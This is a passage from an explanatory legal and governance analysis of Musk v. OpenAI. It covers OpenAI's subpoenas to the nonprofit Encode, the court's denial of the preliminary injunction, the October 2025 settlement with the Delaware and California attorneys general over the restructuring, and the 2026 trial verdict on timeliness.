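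Encode had not publicly named its individual donors. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and on the Not For Private Gain letter, said OpenAI could have found the funding information in the brief, but the brief names only who paid for it. OpenAI also had some reason to ask about the Future of Life Institute, since Musk had given it $10 million in 2015.

The rest of Page's criticism is stronger. He wrote that it is highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for filing an amicus brief. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had filed one too, and Page joked that he expected OpenAI to subpoena her as well. The four subpoenaed groups he discussed had all campaigned against the restructuring, and three of them had filed nothing in the case. Page said OpenAI was entitled to evidence that Musk was harassing it, but only through narrow requests, and only where it had some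 basis for suspecting a connection to Musk.

Encode had explained in its brief why it supported Musk's request, and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell pointed out that most of the AI safety community was already skeptical of the restructuring. Kwon seemed to find it strange that a safety group would side with Musk, but Encode's support was not much of a basis for suspicion.

Kwon also defended the word "all" in the SB 53 request, saying that lawyers routinely start with broad language and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. Litigation often does work this way, but Encode objected to the requests in writing, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon described the contact between the lawyers as civil and said Encode's side had denied having some of the documents and refused to provide others. He gave no example of OpenAI narrowing a request.

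James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, told Field that broad demands might be appropriate between two huge companies but were "really oppressive" for small nonprofits, which would have to pay lawyers whether they complied or resisted. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover their legal fees.

The evidence that OpenAI set out to intimidate its critics is circumstantial, mainly the timing and breadth of the requests and the choice of targets. Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered such cases for 20 years without seeing a company behave this way, suggested instead that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That might explain why the requests were so broad. But when Kwon learned of the complaints, he called the subpoena to Encode "a routine step in litigation" and did not apologize.

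### What the judges decided

A magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, did limit OpenAI's demands for evidence, but the ruling was about Musk's bid. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported on 29 August that the judge had blocked, for the time being, further demands for documents and testimony about the offer and any role Meta and Zuckerberg had in it. Field quoted an earlier warning from the court that it was reconsidering its decision to allow such requests after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening".

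Calvin cited the court's criticism in his own defense. It supports his complaint that OpenAI was asking for too much, but it did not settle whether OpenAI could demand Encode's messages about SB 53. When someone outside a case objects to a subpoena for documents, the side that issued it can ask a judge to enforce it, but OpenAI apparently never did so with Encode. By October the period for gathering evidence had closed, and Kwon wrote "that's that".

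### Dissent inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the company on the day Calvin posted his account. He wrote that he was speaking for himself, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", and that "this doesn't seem great". Achiam agreed with Kwon that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and took no position on SB 53. He worried that OpenAI could become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

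He compared the episode with an earlier scandal over agreements that barred departing employees from criticizing OpenAI, a mistake he said the company had recognized and corrected. Kwon continued to defend the subpoenas. In 2026, The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders were uneasy about the newly restructured OpenAI.

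## How did the court rule, and what became of the restructuring?

Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief in early 2025 and, in the same order, let Musk respond to a brief from Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings. Law360's *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025) covered his response on 8 January, so the order probably came after that.

Jennings took no position on the injunction. She told the judge that she was reviewing the restructuring and would go to court if she found it betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose or shortchanged the nonprofit. Like Encode, she cited *Oberly*, but quoted a different passage, about threats to a charity's goals. Musk's lawyers welcomed her review but said it came late and could not protect him or xAI. Her review also gave the judge a reason to leave the restructuring to the officials responsible for charities, though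 the judge did not cite it when she ruled.

The judge later refused a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees, in a footnote to an order on which of Musk's claims to dismiss. The former employees wanted to tell her what had happened inside the company, and such facts normally have to come from witnesses the other side can question. Encode had no inside knowledge and argued from public documents. Timing probably mattered too, since Encode filed while she was considering the injunction, which required her to weigh the public interest, and the former employees filed after she had denied the injunction.

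### The hearing in February

The judge heard Musk's motion for three hours on 4 February 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025), she told his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, that she had last granted a preliminary injunction in 2020, in Epic Games' case against Apple. She had granted only part of that request, and the trial followed within eight months. Toberoff suggested a trial in late 2026 or early 2027, so an injunction could have delayed OpenAI's plans for about two years.

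The judge also thought Musk was asking for too much. "Your language would effectively have me running the business," she said. This was a problem for the request Encode supported, because it covered any transfer of material assets as well as the conversion. Encode did not propose a narrower order, such as one that only stopped the nonprofit from giving up control.

The judge was surprised that Musk had given OpenAI about $45 million without a written contract, which she called "a lot of money to do on a handshake". She doubted that his company faced irreparable harm, since it had raised $11 billion, and described the dispute as "billionaires versus billionaires". But she thought his state-law claims, including the charitable trust claim, were probably plausible, and said something in the case would go to trial.

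### A toss-up over the emails

On 4 March, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied all four of Musk's requests. She found too little evidence of an agreement to deprive competitors of investment and held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge shared board members or self-dealing.

The request to block the conversion was a much closer question. Musk had to show that his donations had created a charitable trust or an enforceable contract, but no gift agreement set out any conditions. He relied mainly on emails. In June 2015, Altman described a plan for a nonprofit working "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In September 2017, when Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI, Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

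OpenAI's lawyers argued that there was no evidence its founders had solicited Musk's money on those terms. The judge disagreed and called the emails "highly suggestive". But other messages implied that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She concluded that his chance of winning was a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

She then held that the other three factors depended on the first and would help Musk only if there was a trust. In that case, preventing a breach would be in the public interest and the balance of equities would favor him. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a business causes irreparable harm.

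Under the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale, serious questions about the merits can be enough if the other factors are strong. A toss-up over whether a trust existed sounds like a serious question, and the judge had said that the equities would "certainly" favor Musk if one did. She described the sliding scale at the start of her analysis but never explained why it did not help him, which is the least satisfying part of the order. She would probably answer that the other factors could not make up for doubts about the trust because they also depended on its existence.

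It also meant that Encode could not have won the motion for Musk, because the outcome depended on what he, Altman and Brockman had promised each other, and Encode had nothing to add about that.

### The public interest without AI safety

Gonzalez Rogers did not mention Encode or its brief in the order. She agreed that the public might benefit from an injunction, but for different reasons. She cited OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, which Encode had not quoted. The cited passages commit OpenAI to charitable purposes, rule out private gain and describe its work as funding AI research and technology that will benefit the public. They also state that OpenAI will seek to open-source its technology "when applicable", but they do not mention safety.

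The judge's discussion of irreparable harm was about tax. At the hearing, she had asked whether Musk was complaining that people should not get a tax deduction for donating to a nonprofit that then turns their money into a business, and his lawyers had said he was. This concern is closer to Hinton's remark about OpenAI's tax benefits than to anything in Encode's brief. It is also a slightly odd example of irreparable harm, because courts can usually remedy misuse of money by ordering repayment.

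The judge came closest to discussing AI risk when she quoted a 2016 email in which Musk called AI a double-edged sword and urged caution. Musk wrote the email to explain why OpenAI existed, and she cited it as evidence of the terms on which he had donated.

### Was standing the obstacle?

Some opponents of the restructuring thought the ruling was much worse for OpenAI than the headlines suggested. They believed the judge considered the conversion probably unlawful and refused to stop it mainly because Musk's standing was uncertain, so an attorney general, whose standing nobody could dispute, might have won. Others replied that the obstacle was the factual question of whether the emails had created a trust.

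The judge's eleventh footnote supports the reply. OpenAI had challenged Musk's standing, but she found it "sufficient as a settlor" (someone who sets up a trust) for the purposes of the motion. American legal authorities have traditionally let only attorneys general and people with a special interest in a charitable trust sue to enforce it. The more recent *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law, also lets settlors sue. The judge followed the *Restatement* and refused to dismiss the claim for lack of standing.

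The two questions are still connected, because Musk could be a settlor only if there was a trust. And the opponents were right that an attorney general would have had a stronger case. OpenAI is a charity whether or not Musk's emails created a trust, so a state could have relied on the charity's certificate of incorporation and its directors' duties. But the judge had not said such a case would succeed. In all her favorable comments about an injunction, she assumed that a trust existed and had been breached.

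The judge denied the injunction but offered Musk a quick trial. The full case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028, but because of the public interest at stake, she was prepared to try the claim over OpenAI's conversion plan, and perhaps the related contract claims, in the fall of 2025.

### OpenAI keeps the nonprofit in charge

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the most contested part of the plan. It would still turn its for-profit subsidiary into a PBC, but the nonprofit would control the new company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

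OpenAI may have had another reason. Not For Private Gain cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was already considering giving the nonprofit special powers over the PBC's board. The newspaper suggested that these powers might help OpenAI fend off a hostile takeover, and Musk had just made his bid.

The May plan did not address Encode's main objection. In its letter that month, Not For Private Gain warned that the PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless OpenAI wrote one into the company's certificate. The existing for-profit's operating agreement already contained such a duty. OpenAI also faced a separate petition to Bonta from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

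### The October settlement with the states

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. Jennings had been reviewing it for more than a year with her own financial adviser. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

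The two states attached conditions, and these restored some of what Encode had said the public would lose:

| What Encode wanted to protect | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit becomes a minority stockholder | The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, but does not manage the business |
| Directors' duty to put safety first | Directors balance the mission against profit | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security, and balance interests on everything else |
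| Stop-and-assist commitment | No commitment to keep it | The PBC adopts the charter, but not in its certificate |
| Power to cancel equity | No provision | No provision |

The nonprofit's control of the PBC comes from special shares called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create new shares that carry a vote on directors. The nonprofit's board may give up its Class N shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, which gives the state time to go to court but no veto.

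The nonprofit's power to appoint directors matters less if the same people sit on both boards. At first, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also served on the PBC's board, and the states required only one more nonprofit director from outside the PBC's board within a year. Not For Private Gain also noted that stockholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, those stockholders would need about 90% of the shares the nonprofit doesn't own to reach two-thirds without it.

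Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board fired Altman in 2023, but he returned within days, so the firing is weak evidence against Weissman's claim. The new terms give the nonprofit clear legal powers, but its directors must be willing to use them against a company that most of them also help run.

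Encode had objected that a PBC's directors would weigh safety against stockholders' financial interests. The PBC's certificate of incorporation now bars its directors from considering those interests when they decide safety and security issues. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's first chair under the new structure, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

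This is a bigger improvement than the right to appoint directors, because it changes what directors may consider. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) still ranked it as the most important concession. But much of its effect depends on what counts as a safety issue. The rule does not clearly cover lobbying, for example, which could affect safety a great deal. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI had not published when the deal closed.

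The states can also enforce these terms. Jennings and Bonta can take the nonprofit's directors to court for neglecting their duties, and California can sue over a breach of its agreement. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Under the December 2024 plan, the states would have had almost no say over the PBC.

The two states describe the stop-and-assist term a little differently. California has the PBC publish the charter, which California says describes the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice says the PBC must use those principles. Not For Private Gain welcomed the renewed promise but pointed out that it would have to be in the PBC's certificate to bind the company legally. The safety rule might help, because directors who treated a race with a careful rival as a safety issue could not continue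 it just to protect profits. But neither state required directors to treat it that way.

Encode was right that the nonprofit would lose its power to cancel investors' equity, which had let the board remove a financial pressure to continue development. Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's list of commitments includes such a power, and the restructuring also ended the caps on investors' profits. The nonprofit received a warrant for additional shares that takes effect if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This gives the nonprofit a financial reason to want rapid growth, and Not For Private Gain worried that it would encourage the nonprofit to favor speed over caution.

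Tyler Whitmer, who had signed Encode's brief, was fairly positive about the outcome. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, he called the loss of the nonprofit's exclusive control over AGI "poignant", but he thought the states had won major concessions compared with the "flagrant misappropriation" in the original plan. Under the old structure, OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights to the company's technology, but the restructuring ended both protections.

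Toberoff dismissed the settlement as "a hastily arranged deal" that could not excuse unlawful conduct. "Hastily" is hard to reconcile with a review that lasted more than a year. But the settlement did not end Musk's lawsuit, and California's memorandum states that its terms do not affect other cases.

### The trial

The trial opened in late April 2026, later than the date the judge had offered. Musk had dropped his fraud claims days earlier, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, but he still wanted about $134 billion and an order against the conversion. On 27 April, he spent the day attacking OpenAI's leaders on X. The next day, before opening statements, Gonzalez Rogers asked both sides to stop making things worse on social media, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026) reported.

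Some of the testimony concerned the weakness of the old structure. In a video deposition, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said that Altman had deceived senior leaders and created distrust among them. She had still wanted him to stay as chief executive during the leadership crisis because she feared that OpenAI might fall apart. Her account helps explain why the nonprofit's board could not uphold its decision to fire him.

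The court had expected the trial to last until about 21 May, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026). On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. A late claim can fail however strong it is, so the verdict did not settle whether his donations had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. The question the judge had called a toss-up in March 2025 remained open.

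Musk's appeal first has to overcome that deadline. If it does, the appeals court would normally send the case back for a decision on the trust itself. If Musk won there, a court would have to decide whether to unwind a finished restructuring, which his lawyers had warned would be slow and expensive.
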